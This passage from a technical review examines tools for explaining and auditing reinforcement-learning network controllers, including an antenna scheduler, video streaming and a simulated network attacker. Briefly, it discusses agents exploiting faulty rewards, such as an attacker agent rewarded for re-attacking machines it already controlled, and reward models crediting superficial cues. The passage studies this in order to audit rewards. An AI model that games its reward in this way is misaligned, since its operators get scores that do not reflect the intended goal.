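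There may have been little to gain because the low-delay buffer could have been almost empty under either reward. In the traffic that Fiandrino and colleagues describe for this controller, a low-delay user receives only about 89 kbps on average, compared with 4 Mbps for a broadband user. The symbols could also hide an improvement, since "lowest quarter" is relative to the recorded values. If each version's quarters come from its own record, two versions can look alike even though one has much smaller buffers. The comparison also uses buffer size, so it can't show how much the reweighting changed delay itself.

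### SIA: from a reading to a graph

SIA adds forecasts to the symbols. Its symbol for each measurement has three parts, which Jabbari and colleagues illustrate with a throughput reading that has just risen from 12.3 to 15.7 Mbps.

| Part | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Change | A rise of 27.6%, above the threshold of 5% | Increasing |
| Level | Between the 60th percentile of past readings (13.8 Mbps) and the 80th (18.2 Mbps) | High |
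| Trend | Forecasts of 14.9, 13.2, 11.8 and 9.7 Mbps, a fall of about 1.7 per step, which ranks at the 23rd percentile of past slopes | Dropping |

The symbol therefore means "throughput increased to a high level but will probably drop". With three kinds of change, five levels and three trends, there are at most 45 possible symbols for a measurement.

These labels are also relative. "Dropping" covers every slope below the 40th percentile of past slopes, so a slow rise would count as dropping on a connection that has mostly been speeding up.

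SIA then builds a separate graph for each measurement. The nodes are the measurement's symbols, and the arrows are the actions the controller took between one symbol and the next. Each arrow has a count, a probability and an average reward. Separate graphs stay small, which makes the tool fast, but they don't show which values of different measurements occurred together. For example, the average reward for an action at "high throughput" mixes moments when the buffer was full with moments when it was empty.

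SIA draws a graph of the whole policy, with actions as nodes. Suppose a scheduler can serve either all or half of a group of users, and its record over eight steps is as follows.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | All | All | Half | All | All | All | Half | Half |
| Reward | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The node "all" has a frequency of five in eight and an average reward of 0.70. The node "half" has a frequency of three in eight and an average reward of 0.80. Of the five moves out of "all", three return to "all" and two lead to "half", so the arrows are labelled 60% and 40%. The graph shows that the scheduler more often chooses the action with the lower average reward, but it leaves out the conditions the scheduler faced at each step.

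For a single decision, SIA gives each measurement an influence score. For each measurement, it looks up how often the controller chose each action when that measurement had its current symbol, then averages these probabilities over all measurements. A measurement's score is the distance between its probabilities and the average, multiplied by a weight that is largest when the controller chose the action the measurement's history suggests.

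A score takes 0.65 milliseconds to compute, compared with 141 for SHAP and 159 for LIME. In one episode, the antenna scheduler cut a group's allocation. The score for data recently sent to that group rose to nearly 0.8, and the scheduler then raised the allocation. If all measurements point to the same action, every score is zero, even if the controller relies heavily on them.

### The antenna scheduler

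The antenna scheduler chooses which users a base station serves together on the same frequency. If two users' radio channels are too alike, the station can't separate their signals, and both users' connections slow down.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Resource Scheduler for Massive MIMO Networks* (An, Segarra and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scheduler that Jabbari and colleagues later examined. At each step, a simple program sorts the users into groups. It picks a user at random and adds every other user whose channel's correlation with the channels of all current members is below a threshold (0.5 in the paper's experiments). It then starts a new group from the remaining users. Members of a group can therefore share a frequency without much interference. For each user, the scheduler receives the group label, the best speed the user could reach alone, and the total data the user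 has transmitted so far. It outputs the set of users to serve.

The reward at each step weights throughput and fairness equally:

$$R=\beta\,\gamma+(1-\beta)\,J,\qquad \beta=0.5.$$

Here γ is the combined speed of the users served, scaled between 0 and 1 (it is not a discount factor). J is Jain's fairness index, computed from the users' total data so far.

Jabbari and colleagues drew a policy graph showing how the scheduler treats Group 0 in a setup with seven users. They describe this group as the users with the best channels and say that the scheduler should aim to serve it. In the original design, the label means only that the group's members are compatible with one another, not that they have good channels, although the first group is filled before the others and is probably the largest.

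The scheduler's most frequent action gave Group 0 all of the resources and earned an average reward of 0.73, but giving the group 85% earned 0.80. The higher reward surprised Jabbari and colleagues, because serving other groups at the same time should cause interference and lower the reward.

Jabbari and colleagues attribute the frequency of the first action to a lack of alternatives, since users fell into more than one group in only 17% of steps. In 72% of those steps, or about 12% of all steps, the scheduler diverted resources from Group 0 to other groups. The researchers regard this diversion as the flaw in the policy and attribute it to the fairness term. In their account, the term soon stops responding to individual decisions, and the scheduler then favors short-term throughput despite the added interference.

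### How Jain's index saturates

For n users with totals x₁ to xₙ, Jain's index is

$$J=\frac{(x_1+x_2+\dots+x_n)^2}{n\,(x_1^2+x_2^2+\dots+x_n^2)}.$$

It equals 1 when all totals are the same and 1/n when one of n users has everything. Suppose seven users have equal totals and one then receives an extra unit.

| Units each user already has | Index after the extra unit | Shortfall from 1 |
|---|---|---|
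| 1 | 0.914 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 0.9988 | 0.0012 |
| 100 | 0.999988 | 0.000012 |

In the first row, the squared sum is 8² = 64 and the sum of squares is 6 + 4 = 10, so the index is 64/70. In general, if each of the seven users starts with x units and one receives an extra unit, the index falls short of 1 by 6/(7(7x² + 2x + 1)). When x is ten times as large, the same extra unit lowers the index by roughly a hundredth as much.

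The fairness term has a weight of one half in the reward, so at 100 units each, the extra unit lowers the reward by about 0.000006. An improvement of 0.01 in the throughput term raises it by 0.005, about 800 times as much. The imbalance stays in the totals, so it also lowers later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the losses add up to at most 100 times the first one, or 0.0006, which is about an eighth of the throughput gain.

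An experiment with SymbXRL suggests that the fairness term gives users little protection. Duttagupta and colleagues barred the same kind of scheduler from serving one user for about 500 steps, starting at step 1,700. If all seven users had received one unit per step before the ban, and the other six continued to during it, the index would fall only to 0.993 by the end. The reward would lose about 0.003 per step.

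In the experiment, SymbXRL replaced the scheduler's choices with high-reward past actions that left this user out. The cumulative reward rose above that of the unrestricted scheduler, while the user received nothing. When Duttagupta and colleagues instead deleted the user from each decision, the reward fell, which they attributed to lost throughput.

Whether that makes the term faulty depends on the time scale the operator cares about. An and colleagues simulated one-millisecond steps, so 500 steps last half a second. Someone on a call might notice a gap that long, though someone downloading a file would not.

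The index is least sensitive when the users' totals are nearly equal. If six users have 100 units and the seventh has 50, one more unit for the seventh raises the index by 0.0014, more than a hundred times the size of the change when all seven are equal. The reward would therefore still fall if the scheduler neglected one user for long enough.

### Whether saturation caused the diversion

Saturation alone would discourage the behaviour that Jabbari and colleagues attribute to it. Once the index stays near 1, the reward is roughly half the throughput term plus a constant. An and colleagues compute each user's speed from the ratio of signal strength to interference plus noise, so interference already lowers the throughput term. A scheduler that maximised this reward would mix groups only where mixing delivered more data in total.

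The average rewards also fit this reading badly. If the index is 1, an average reward of 0.73 implies a throughput term of 0.46, and 0.80 implies 0.60. The steps with a partial allocation would then have delivered more data than the steps in which Group 0 got everything.

These averages also come from different situations. If the percentage is Group 0's share of the resources, as Jabbari and colleagues describe it, a partial allocation is possible only when another group is present. Steps with no other group make up 83% of the total, and steps in which the scheduler had a choice and still gave Group 0 everything add about 5%. So roughly 95% of the full allocations behind the 0.73 average happened when no other group was competing for resources.

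Such a mixture can reverse a comparison. In the invented example below, full allocation is better in both kinds of channel conditions, but its average is lower because the scheduler uses it mostly when conditions are poor.

| Channel conditions | Reward at 100% | Reward at 85% | Share of the 100% steps | Share of the 85% steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.85 | 0.83 | 20% | 80% |
| Poor | 0.70 | 0.68 | 80% | 20% |
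| Average reward | 0.73 | 0.80 | | |

An analyst could remove this problem by comparing the two actions only in steps with the same groups and similar channels, or by replaying each step in a simulator, once with each action.

The meaning of "85%" is uncertain too. In SymbXRL, which has two of the same lead researchers, the percentage is the share of a group's members that the scheduler serves. With seven users, 85% would then mean six of seven members or five of six. The action might leave out one member of Group 0 and involve no other group, in which case interference between groups would not contribute to the difference in reward.

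Poor training is a serious alternative explanation. Duttagupta and colleagues used SymbXRL to override the scheduler with actions that had earned more reward in similar past states. The overrides raised the median cumulative reward by 11.76%. With them, the scheduler served most or all of Group 0 more often, and the number of cases in which it served nobody in Group 1 rose by 13.2%.

The scheduler could evidently have made these better-scoring choices but had not learned to. On average, the desired behaviour scored higher than the odd behaviour, which suggests that the reward was not the cause. The overrides covered ten test episodes with fast-moving users and no direct line of sight to the base station, so the result may not hold in every condition in which Jabbari and colleagues saw diversion.

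The training algorithm also seems to matter. Duttagupta and colleagues compared the original scheduler with one trained with a different algorithm, presumably on the same reward. The second scheduler settled on serving as many Group 0 users as it could and repeated that choice 90% of the time, while the original kept switching between serving more and fewer of them.

The original scheduler may also have had too little training. An and colleagues list 800 training episodes for their own experiments, while the final scheduler in the SymbXRL study had 205. The data differed, and the episodes may have differed in length. Duttagupta and colleagues say the reward had levelled off, but a reward can level off well below its maximum, and the gain of nearly 12% suggests that this one did.

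Missing information could contribute too. An and colleagues gave the scheduler group labels instead of the full channel data to keep the network small. The labels show whether two users are in different groups, but not how badly they would interfere. With only labels, a scheduler might sometimes mix groups when it should not, whatever the reward.

With seven users, there are only 127 possible sets of users to serve, so an analyst could test the reward almost directly. The scheduler's choices do not affect future channel conditions, and once the fairness index has saturated, they hardly affect future rewards. The best action under the written reward is then very nearly the set with the highest combined speed at that step. If that is a mixed set in most of the steps where the scheduler diverted resources, the reward explains the diversion, but if it is Group 0 alone, the cause lies in the training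 or the inputs.

Retraining with a different fairness term would also test the diagnosis. One option is to compute Jain's index over recent steps only. If each user has received about ten units within that window, an extra unit changes the index a hundred times as much as it does when each has received 100. TU Berlin's online textbook *RL for Scheduling and Power Control* recommends another option, which is to add up the logarithms of the users' average speeds so that gains for the slowest users count most.

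Either change would normally strengthen a scheduler's incentive to serve neglected users, including those outside Group 0. If saturation caused the diversion, as Jabbari and colleagues propose, retraining with either change should instead make diversion rarer. They report no such experiment. Most of the materials for it are public, since the code that Duttagupta and colleagues released for SymbXRL includes the scheduler's training scripts, its data and three trained models, none labelled as having a different reward.

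The textbook warns of the opposite failure, in which a scheduler rewarded only for total speed will starve its weakest users. It advises engineers to track fairness separately from the reward during training. *Towards Transparent 6G AI-RAN*, a survey by Guo, Zhong and colleagues of explanation methods for network slicing, also warns that badly shaped rewards can starve users at the edge of a cell. Half of the antenna scheduler's reward is meant to prevent this, but the arithmetic of Jain's index shows that it does so only over long periods.

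### Overriding actions as a remedy

Jabbari and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no retraining. For each measurement with a forecast, SIA finds the present symbol and the predicted next symbol. It then looks up which action earned the highest average reward in past moves from the first symbol to the second. If that average exceeds the average for the scheduler's own choice by more than a set margin (3% in their experiments), SIA substitutes the higher-scoring action. The check takes about a third of a millisecond.

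The overrides raised the antenna scheduler's reward by 12.0%. For the slicing controller, the gain was 25.7%.

Both figures are measured on the controllers' existing reward. The 12.0% gain therefore shows that the scheduler could have obtained more reward under the existing formula, again as one would expect from incomplete training, but it does not show that SIA removed a bias in the formula. The program ranks actions by their past reward, so any fault in the fairness term also affects its choices. If the index was already close to 1, fairness had almost no room to rise, so nearly all of the gain must have come from throughput.

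The slicing result has the same limitation. If buffer size is a poor stand-in for delay, a controller can gain reward by shrinking buffers without a matching reduction in delay.

An override can be evidence about the intended goal if researchers judge it by something other than the reward. In the EXPLORA study, Fiandrino and colleagues judged overrides for broadband by the bitrate users received. One of their rules chose actions by the bitrate that had followed them in the past. Across their experiments, overrides raised the median bitrate by 4%, with gains of 10% in the tail of the distribution.

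For the antenna scheduler, the corresponding measurements would be each user's speed over short periods and the share of steps with diverted resources, before and after the override. Jabbari and colleagues report neither. Duttagupta and colleagues do show how the scheduler's choices changed under their overrides, including that it excluded Group 1 more often while the reward rose. An operator who wants the most data through the network would welcome that change, but one worried about the users in Group 1 might not.

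## Splitting expected reward into its parts: video streaming

Reward decomposition compares two actions available in the same situation by how much of each reward term the controller is expected to collect after each action. The average reward on a policy graph, by contrast, combines the reward terms and the different situations in which the controller took an action.

### One expected return for each term

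The Q-function Q(s, a) of a policy is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If the reward is a sum of terms, the Q-function is a sum too:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c} Q_c(s,a),$$

where Q_c counts only the reward from term c. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used these separate functions to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. Their "reward difference explanation" lists the difference between the two actions for every term.

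For the earlier two-piece choice between staying at 1.85 Mbps and moving up to 2.85 Mbps with an expected stall of 0.2 seconds, Pensieve's linear reward splits as follows.

| Term | Moving up | Staying | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 5.70 | 3.70 | +2.00 |
| Quality change | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Stalling | −0.86 | 0 | −0.86 |
| Total | 3.84 | 3.70 | +0.14 |

Some rewards have ten or more terms, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation. It contains the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages, and the smallest set of disadvantages that makes all of those advantages necessary. In the example, quality alone outweighs the 1.86 points of disadvantages. Only one disadvantage is needed to complete the explanation, and the rule is to use the largest, which is the quality change. The short version therefore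 omits stalling, a disadvantage nearly as large, so an auditor who suspects the stall penalty needs the full list.

The separate functions must all describe the same policy, but an earlier method trained each term's function as if all later actions would serve that term alone. In streaming, the quality function would then be based on choosing top quality for the rest of the video, and the stalling function on choosing the lowest bitrate. No controller could do both, so the sum of the functions would be wrong. Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this effect in a small grid world. An agent standing next to a treasure kept walking into a wall, because its gold function counted the gold from a later detour while its treasure function still counted the treasure afterwards. Their own method first finds the next action a⁺ with the highest total, then updates every term's function towards r_c + γQ_c(s′,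 a⁺). They proved that this converges to the correct values when the agent stores a separate value for each state and action.

Juozapaitis and colleagues then applied the method to Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. The reward includes 100 points for landing safely, a 100-point penalty for crashing, penalties for using fuel, and shaping bonuses for approaching the pad slowly and upright. The shaping bonuses determined almost every decision. Even close to the pad, where the researchers expected the risk of a crash to matter most, the short explanation consisted of the bonuses for speed and distance.

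That is a reason to examine the bonuses more closely, but it is not yet evidence of harm. If the bonuses were potential-based, like those that Ng and colleagues proved harmless, their expected total would be the same for every action. Large differences imply that the bonuses are not exactly potential-based, or that the learned values are inaccurate. Juozapaitis and colleagues found inaccurate values in agents trained by the older method. Some of these agents predicted a positive total for reward terms that can only be negative. They traced this error to the optimisation algorithm, and it would not have been visible in a single combined Q-value.

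*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to continuous actions such as engine thrust. It also distinguishes the size of a reward term from its influence, which is how far the preferred action would shift if a designer removed the term. A term can contribute many points but have no influence if the agent collects those points whatever it does.

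In two of MacGlashan and colleagues' examples, odd behaviour or predictions did not come from a wrong final reward. In Lunar Lander, the predicted landing reward stayed flat after touchdown when it should have risen. The simulator waits many steps before giving the landing reward, and the agent's observations do not change during the wait, so it could not tell how soon the reward would come. Adding an input for the time since the craft stopped moving improved the prediction. In the second example, a simulated two-legged robot stood still early in training. The penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward. The researchers started the penalty at a hundredth of its weight and raised it to full weight during training, and across ten trials the robots made significantly more early progress. The final reward was the same as before, so the penalty had obstructed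 learning even though it fit the goal.

### CrystalBox: predicting the parts from outside

Both methods build the separate functions into the agent's training. A network operator may not want to change a controller that already works well, and splitting the functions can hurt performance. MacGlashan and colleagues' first, naive version performed significantly worse than ordinary training until they made two corrections. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) leaves the controller unchanged and trains a second network to predict the consequences of its actions.

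The direct way to estimate expected reward would be to simulate the future many times from the present moment and average the results. Given the next download speed, a simulator can easily work out the buffer level, any stall and the reward. But the download speed depends on conditions across the internet, which nobody can yet model accurately. In training, the simulator takes the next speed from a recording of a real connection, called a trace. This isn't possible while a real viewer is watching, because the next speed hasn't been recorded yet.

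CrystalBox therefore runs its simulations in advance. The finished controller runs on the recorded traces, and at selected moments the program stores the state, the action and the reward that each term yields over five steps. To include alternatives that the controller might not have picked, some runs begin with a forced action, after which the controller takes over again. Patel and colleagues chose five steps because decisions in such systems usually take effect quickly, and because longer totals vary too much from trace to trace.

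With a cut-off of five steps, potential-based bonuses no longer cancel. A harmless bonus for a full buffer could therefore appear to someone auditing the reward as a reason for the controller's choices.

The second network learns to predict the total for each term from a state and an action. It takes the state in the form of the controller's internal summary, which reduces the number of examples it needs. A few shared layers feed a separate branch for each term. An operator enters one state and two actions and receives the predicted totals for quality, quality change and stalling for each action.

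Patel and colleagues tested the predictions on traces that the network had not seen. Nobody can compute the true expected totals, so they compared each prediction with the total observed when the controller ran on the trace. They scaled all totals to between 0 and 1 and recorded the squared error. They let the controller run normally to check predictions for the actions it took. To check a prediction for an action it did not take, they forced that action and let the controller continue from there.

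This test compared CrystalBox with sampling methods on maguro, the best-performing controller on the public streaming platform Puffer, and on Aurora, a congestion controller. The sampling methods averaged simulated outcomes over past traces, picked either at random or from a group that resembled the current connection. CrystalBox had the lowest error for every reward term, for both kinds of action and both controllers. It took under 10 milliseconds, while the sampling methods took 50 to 250.

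Most of the recorded Puffer connections were faster than the highest video bitrate, so the best policy on them is to send top quality, and every method predicts the outcome well. The main comparison therefore used traces on which stalls or drops in quality could occur. In a related test, the sampling methods predicted none of the long stalls, while CrystalBox predicted most of them with few false alarms.

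To show what the predictions add, Patel and colleagues picked two moments with similar recent histories. The controller requested medium quality at the first and high quality at the second. LIME listed recent transmission times, piece sizes and the buffer as the leading inputs for both actions at both moments. CrystalBox predicted that high quality would cause stalling at the first moment but not at the second. This illustrates well what an attribution list leaves out, although it is one hand-picked pair and the reward was not in question.

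A low error means that CrystalBox forecasts consequences well, but not that the controller bases its choices on them. The second network learned from outcomes, so it would forecast the results of a bad action just as accurately. An auditor can therefore use CrystalBox to check whether a rejected action would have scored higher on the written reward, which would point to a fault in the training or the inputs rather than in the reward.

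### Stall weights of 100, 25 and 10

Patel and colleagues also used CrystalBox to adjust a reward. In their scenario, an operator notices that a streaming controller lowers the bitrate even when conditions seem good. For each such moment, CrystalBox predicts the three totals for lowering the bitrate and for holding the last one. The dominant term is the one whose total has the largest absolute difference between these two choices. The operator counts how often each term dominates.

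With a stall weight of 100, stalling was most often the dominant term. Patel and colleagues suspected that the weight was too high and tried 25 and 10. At the lower weights, the controller dropped the bitrate less often in such moments, and stalling was less often the dominant term. They present the tallies in a bar chart without giving the numbers. According to their slides, *Towards Future-Based Explanations for DRL Network Controllers*, they held everything else constant.

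The fall in the number of drops is the more informative result. A fixed controller would have made the same choices whatever the weight, so a new one must have been trained for each weight, though the paper does not describe this step. Changing one number in the reward changed the behaviour, which is fairly good evidence that the heavy stall weight had caused many of the drops.

A hypothetical example shows why the tally is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose holding the bitrate carries a 2% chance of a one-second stall, and dropping it avoids that risk. The expected stall from holding is then 0.02 seconds. The table gives the score for dropping minus the score for holding.

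| Stall weight | Quality | Quality change | Stalling | Total | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.8 | −0.4 | +2.0 | +0.8 | Drop |
| 25 | −0.8 | −0.4 | +0.5 | −0.7 | Hold |
| 10 | −0.8 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −1.0 | Hold |

Here stalling is the only term that favours a drop. Whenever a drop is the better choice, stalling must outweigh the other two terms combined, so it will be the dominant term at any weight, including a sensible one. The drops that need explaining are those in which another term dominates. Some may be sound, for instance if a small drop now prevents a larger one later or allows higher quality a few pieces on. In others, the controller may have dropped the bitrate when holding it would have scored higher.

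In the example, dropping is better at any stall weight above 60. Whether it should be depends on whether viewers would accept a slightly blurrier picture to avoid a 2% risk of a one-second freeze, and nothing in the table bears on that. An operator whose viewers leave at the first freeze might keep the weight at 100 after seeing the same chart. (A weight of 100 looks enormous beside Pensieve's 4.3, but the two are comparable only if both rewards measure quality in the same units.)

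If CrystalBox predicts a stall at a moment that seemed good, the controller may have responded to a real risk that the operator overlooked. Replaying those moments with the bitrate held constant would show how often a stall follows.

An operator needs a measure of success outside the reward to judge that 100 is too high. Patel and colleagues report no stalling times, picture quality, viewing times or ratings for the three controllers, so their results do not show that viewers were better off at 10. Mao and colleagues, working at Facebook, chose their reward weights by checking measured quality and stalls.

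A year before CrystalBox, the same researchers described the opposite case in *Towards Future-Based Explanations for Deep RL Network Controllers* (2023). A controller chose high bitrates on poor connections even though long stalls were predicted, and they concluded that the stall penalty should be higher. That conclusion holds only if choosing high bitrates also had the highest predicted total under the existing reward.

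An operator also can't read the right weight off the chart, because MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the separate predictions hold only for the current policy. The threshold of 60 in the example depends on the controller behaving as before from the next piece onwards. A controller trained on a new weight would make different choices for those later pieces too, which would change the expected stall.

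### Finding the steps that decided the outcome

CrystalBox users must choose which moment to examine. In a long task with a clear result, such as a game, it may be more useful to ask which moments decided the result. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) does this with a model that predicts the final reward of an episode (one complete run of the task) from a recording of the whole episode. The model first summarises each step in light of the steps before it, then relates similar steps and similar episodes to one another. Its last stage computes a weighted sum over the steps, and those with large weights count as critical.

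To repair losing agents, they replayed each lost game up to ten times with random actions at five consecutive critical steps, and stored any actions that turned the loss into a win. In later games, the agent looked up the stored action whenever it met a matching state. Over 500 games, the win rate rose by 2.75 percentage points in the video game Pong, and by 2.91 and 1.21 points in two contests between simulated bodies.

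The gains are modest, but the choice of steps seems to matter. In Pong, the same repair using steps selected with other explanation methods changed the win rate by between −3.66 and +1.89 points. The reward stayed the same throughout, and the final reward in these games reflects winning or losing, so the repair corrected mistakes in the policy and provides no evidence of a fault in the reward.

In *AIRS*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea to security software and did find faults in a reward. Their model calculates new weights for each episode, so it can explain a single run. They applied it to CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of an attacker moving between machines on a company's network.

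In one failed run, the attacking agent kept attacking machines it already controlled. AIRS gave the highest weight to a single step in the middle of the run. When Yu and colleagues replaced the action at that step with a random one and let the agent continue, it took over the entire network. This led them to examine the reward, and they found that the total included no penalty for time and rewarded the agent for attacks between machines it already controlled.

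They then corrected the reward and trained new agents with the same settings. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in 500 runs, on a network laid out as a chain and on one with random connections.

| Reward | Chain | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 80.5% |
| Time cost added | 99.3% | 92.1% |
| No pay for attacking owned machines | 99.6% | 78.5% |
| Both corrections | 99.7% | 92.5% |

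This is stronger evidence than the stall-weight case, because the success rate is separate from the reward. On the random network, nearly all of the improvement came from the time penalty. Removing only the improper reward made the agent slightly worse there. Yu and colleagues suggest this may be because so few actions then earned any reward that the agent had trouble learning. Differences of less than a point mean little, since Yu and colleagues give only one success rate for each design and no spread across repeated training runs. They reported both faults to Microsoft, which acknowledged them and labelled them as enhancements to the simulator.

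After AIRS identified the step, people found the faults by watching what the agent did around it and then reading the reward formula. The importance weights alone could not have shown whether the problem was in the reward or the policy. Both tools explain the reward an agent received, so if an agent scores well by exploiting a faulty formula, the exploit will appear only as a critical step towards a high score.

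### Goals that have no term

The attacker's total did not count time, so a chart of that total by term would have had no bar for it. The main limit of reward decomposition is that it shows the balance among the terms somebody wrote down, but not a goal they left out. Suppose many of a streaming service's viewers pay for mobile data by the gigabyte. The three streaming terms do not count data, so two choices with equal scores on those terms would have identical charts even if one used far more data. The bars would still add up to the whole reward, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that nothing is missing.

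A term that measures the wrong thing is almost as hard to spot. If the reward uses bitrate to measure quality, the "quality" bar grows with the bitrate even for a simple cartoon that looks no better at a higher bitrate.

Researchers are still building on the 2019 method. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey, calls reward decomposition promising, and Saulières lists several studies that combine it with other kinds of explanation. Some newer tools make the reward easier to split. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to identify the parts of a reward function from its code and rewrite the function to return each part separately. This would help an operator who inherits a controller whose reward code mixes the parts together, but the language model can only separate parts that are in the code.

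*IR³* deals with rewards that a neural network learned from examples, which have no written terms. The network's last stage is a weighted sum, so if a second model breaks its inputs into a small set of recognisable features, each feature gets its own share of the reward. These shares can reveal an unintended preference, such as credit for a superficial cue in a chatbot's answer, but a goal that the learned reward ignores would still have no share.

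*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the expected return by time step as well as by reward term. For streaming, this could distinguish a stall expected now from one expected four pieces later. The method can also predict events, whether or not they appear in the reward. An operator worried about data use could ask for the expected gigabytes under each action, but would first have to think of asking about data use.

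*SPOTting the Future* (2026) moves further from the reward terms by sampling many possible futures under a policy and arranging them in a tree. In a simulated traffic-control task, the tree revealed weaknesses that explanations of single time steps had missed in how the controller handled disruptions it could only partly observe. Someone reading the tree might notice a harm that no reward term measures, but the developers have not yet run user studies.

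## Simplified copies of a controller, and faults that were not in the reward

Unlike reward decomposition, which starts from the terms of the reward, some tools start from the policy. They fit a simpler model, called a surrogate model, that imitates the controller, so that an operator can read the surrogate instead of the neural network. Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate reproduces the controller.

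A good copy reproduces a controller's faults as well as its skills, so it can help an operator find those faults. In most of the cases researchers have worked through, however, the fault came from the training or the inputs, so an operator who blamed the reward would have changed a formula that was not causing the problem.

### Fitting a decision tree to a controller

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether the buffer holds less than five seconds of video. In *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2020), Meng, Wang and colleagues fitted trees to Pensieve and to a controller that schedules traffic in data centres. Their tool, Metis, trains a tree to imitate the network. It adapts VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018).

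Metis fits a decision tree to the network's choices and then lets the tree run. When the tree strays from the network's course, Metis hands control back to the network, records how it recovers, adds those choices to the data and fits the tree again. It repeats this until the tree stays close to the network's course. Fitting a tree once to a record of the network in ordinary use would be simpler, but small mistakes can lead such a tree into situations that the record doesn't cover. For instance, the tree may request too high a bitrate, drain the buffer, and then have no example of what to do with an empty one.

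Metis then draws a new training set in which consequential moments appear more often. The chance of drawing a recorded state s is proportional to

$$V(s)-\min_{a}Q(s,a),$$

where V(s) is the return expected from that state under the network's policy, and Q(s, a) is the return expected if the first action is a. The difference is the cost of the worst possible choice. Meng and colleagues found that this step improved the tree's score on 73% of their network recordings, with a median gain of 1.5% across all of them.

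These losses are calculated from the reward that trained the controller, so a faulty reward can also distort the copy. Suppose the buffer holds one second of video and the link carries 1 Mbps. Requesting a chunk at 4.3 Mbps would freeze the picture for about 16 seconds, which would lower the score by about 70 points at Pensieve's stall weight of 4.3 but by only about 8 at a weight of 0.5. With the lighter penalty, such moments would make up a smaller share of the tree's training data, so the tree would be least reliable in the situations that someone auditing the stall penalty most needs to examine.

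Finally, Metis prunes branches that add little accuracy. Meng and colleagues cut the tree for Pensieve from up to 1,000 leaves (the end points that specify an action) to 200. The pruned tree's average score was within 0.6% of the network's, although it chose the same bitrate in only 84.3% of decisions. Most of the disagreements presumably came when two bitrates were worth nearly the same. Smaller trees of equal quality may exist, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER does not find the best tradeoff between size and performance.

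Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, designed Trustee, a tool that selects trees for fidelity instead of reward. They built it mainly for models that detect attacks on networks, but it needs only a model and a set of inputs. Trustee fits a tree to a random sample of the model's decisions, finds cases that the tree gets wrong, adds the model's answers to the data, and repeats. It keeps the tree with the highest fidelity and cuts it down to the branches that handle the most cases. A different random sample could produce a different tree, so Trustee runs the whole procedure several times and outputs the tree that agrees most with the others.

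Keeping the most-used branches makes sense for catching a shortcut that a model uses constantly, and Jacobs and colleagues argue that the remaining branches often reflect overfitting. In a streaming controller, though, a rare branch may describe what happens when the buffer is almost empty, and reward bias might appear only there. A human expert also has to interpret the report that Trustee produces on the tree. Jacobs and colleagues stress that finding no fault this way does not prove a model trustworthy.

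### From internal activations to named concepts

Even an accurate tree can be hard to read. In *Agua*, Patel, Han and colleagues (2025) fitted a Trustee tree to Gelato, a controller for live television on the Puffer platform. The tree had 195 decision nodes, or 61 after pruning. They used the pruned tree to explain why Gelato had picked a low bitrate while its buffer was recovering. The explanation was a path of seven conditions on the buffer, the sizes of past chunks and the quality of upcoming ones.

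Agua, whose developers include all three CrystalBox developers, instead explains decisions with phrases such as "volatile network conditions". First, a language model generates a list of concepts from a survey of the field, and an operator edits the list. The final lists had 16 concepts for streaming and eight for congestion control. The language model then writes a description of each recorded input. A second model, which represents texts as lists of numbers, rates the description's similarity to each concept as low, medium or high.

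These ratings serve as training data for the surrogate, which has two parts. A small network learns to predict the ratings from the controller's internal activations, the numbers that its own layers compute from an input. A linear model then learns to predict the controller's output from the predicted ratings:

$$y = W^{\top}\delta(h(x)) + b.$$

Here x is the input, h(x) the activations, δ the small network, and W and b the fitted weights. Because the output is a sum, an operator can see how much each concept contributes to an action. The language model is used only during training.

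The concept that contributed most to Gelato's low bitrate was "extreme network degradation", and "recent improvement" contributed a little. Patel and colleagues checked this against the record. The time needed to deliver each two-second piece of video had risen from one second to three and then fallen to two, which fits both concepts.

### Comparing fidelity and size

Patel and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of unseen inputs on which the copy and the original gave the same output. The congestion controller was Aurora, and the third model detects attacks that flood a server with traffic. They built two versions of Agua, using openly available language models for one and OpenAI's for the other.

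| Controller or model | Trustee, full tree | Trustee, pruned | Agua, open models | Agua, OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming | 0.946 | 0.949 | 0.982 | 0.983 |
| Congestion control | 0.215 | 0.235 | 0.932 | 0.936 |
| Attack detection | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

On congestion control, the trees' decisions differed from Aurora's more than three-quarters of the time, so an auditor who read their rules would mostly learn about the trees rather than Aurora. Pruning did not cause the mismatch, because the full tree did slightly worse than the pruned one. A tree this inaccurate would probably also be a poor replacement for the controller. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that trees perform badly when they are poor approximations of the policy they copy.

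However, the comparison probably overstates the advantage of concepts over raw inputs. Agua starts from the controller's activations, so the controller's own layers have already done much of the processing, while Trustee starts from raw measurements. The measure also gives no credit for choosing an action close to the controller's. Aurora chooses among adjustments from halving the sending rate to doubling it, and a copy that raises the rate slightly too much scores no better than one that halves it.

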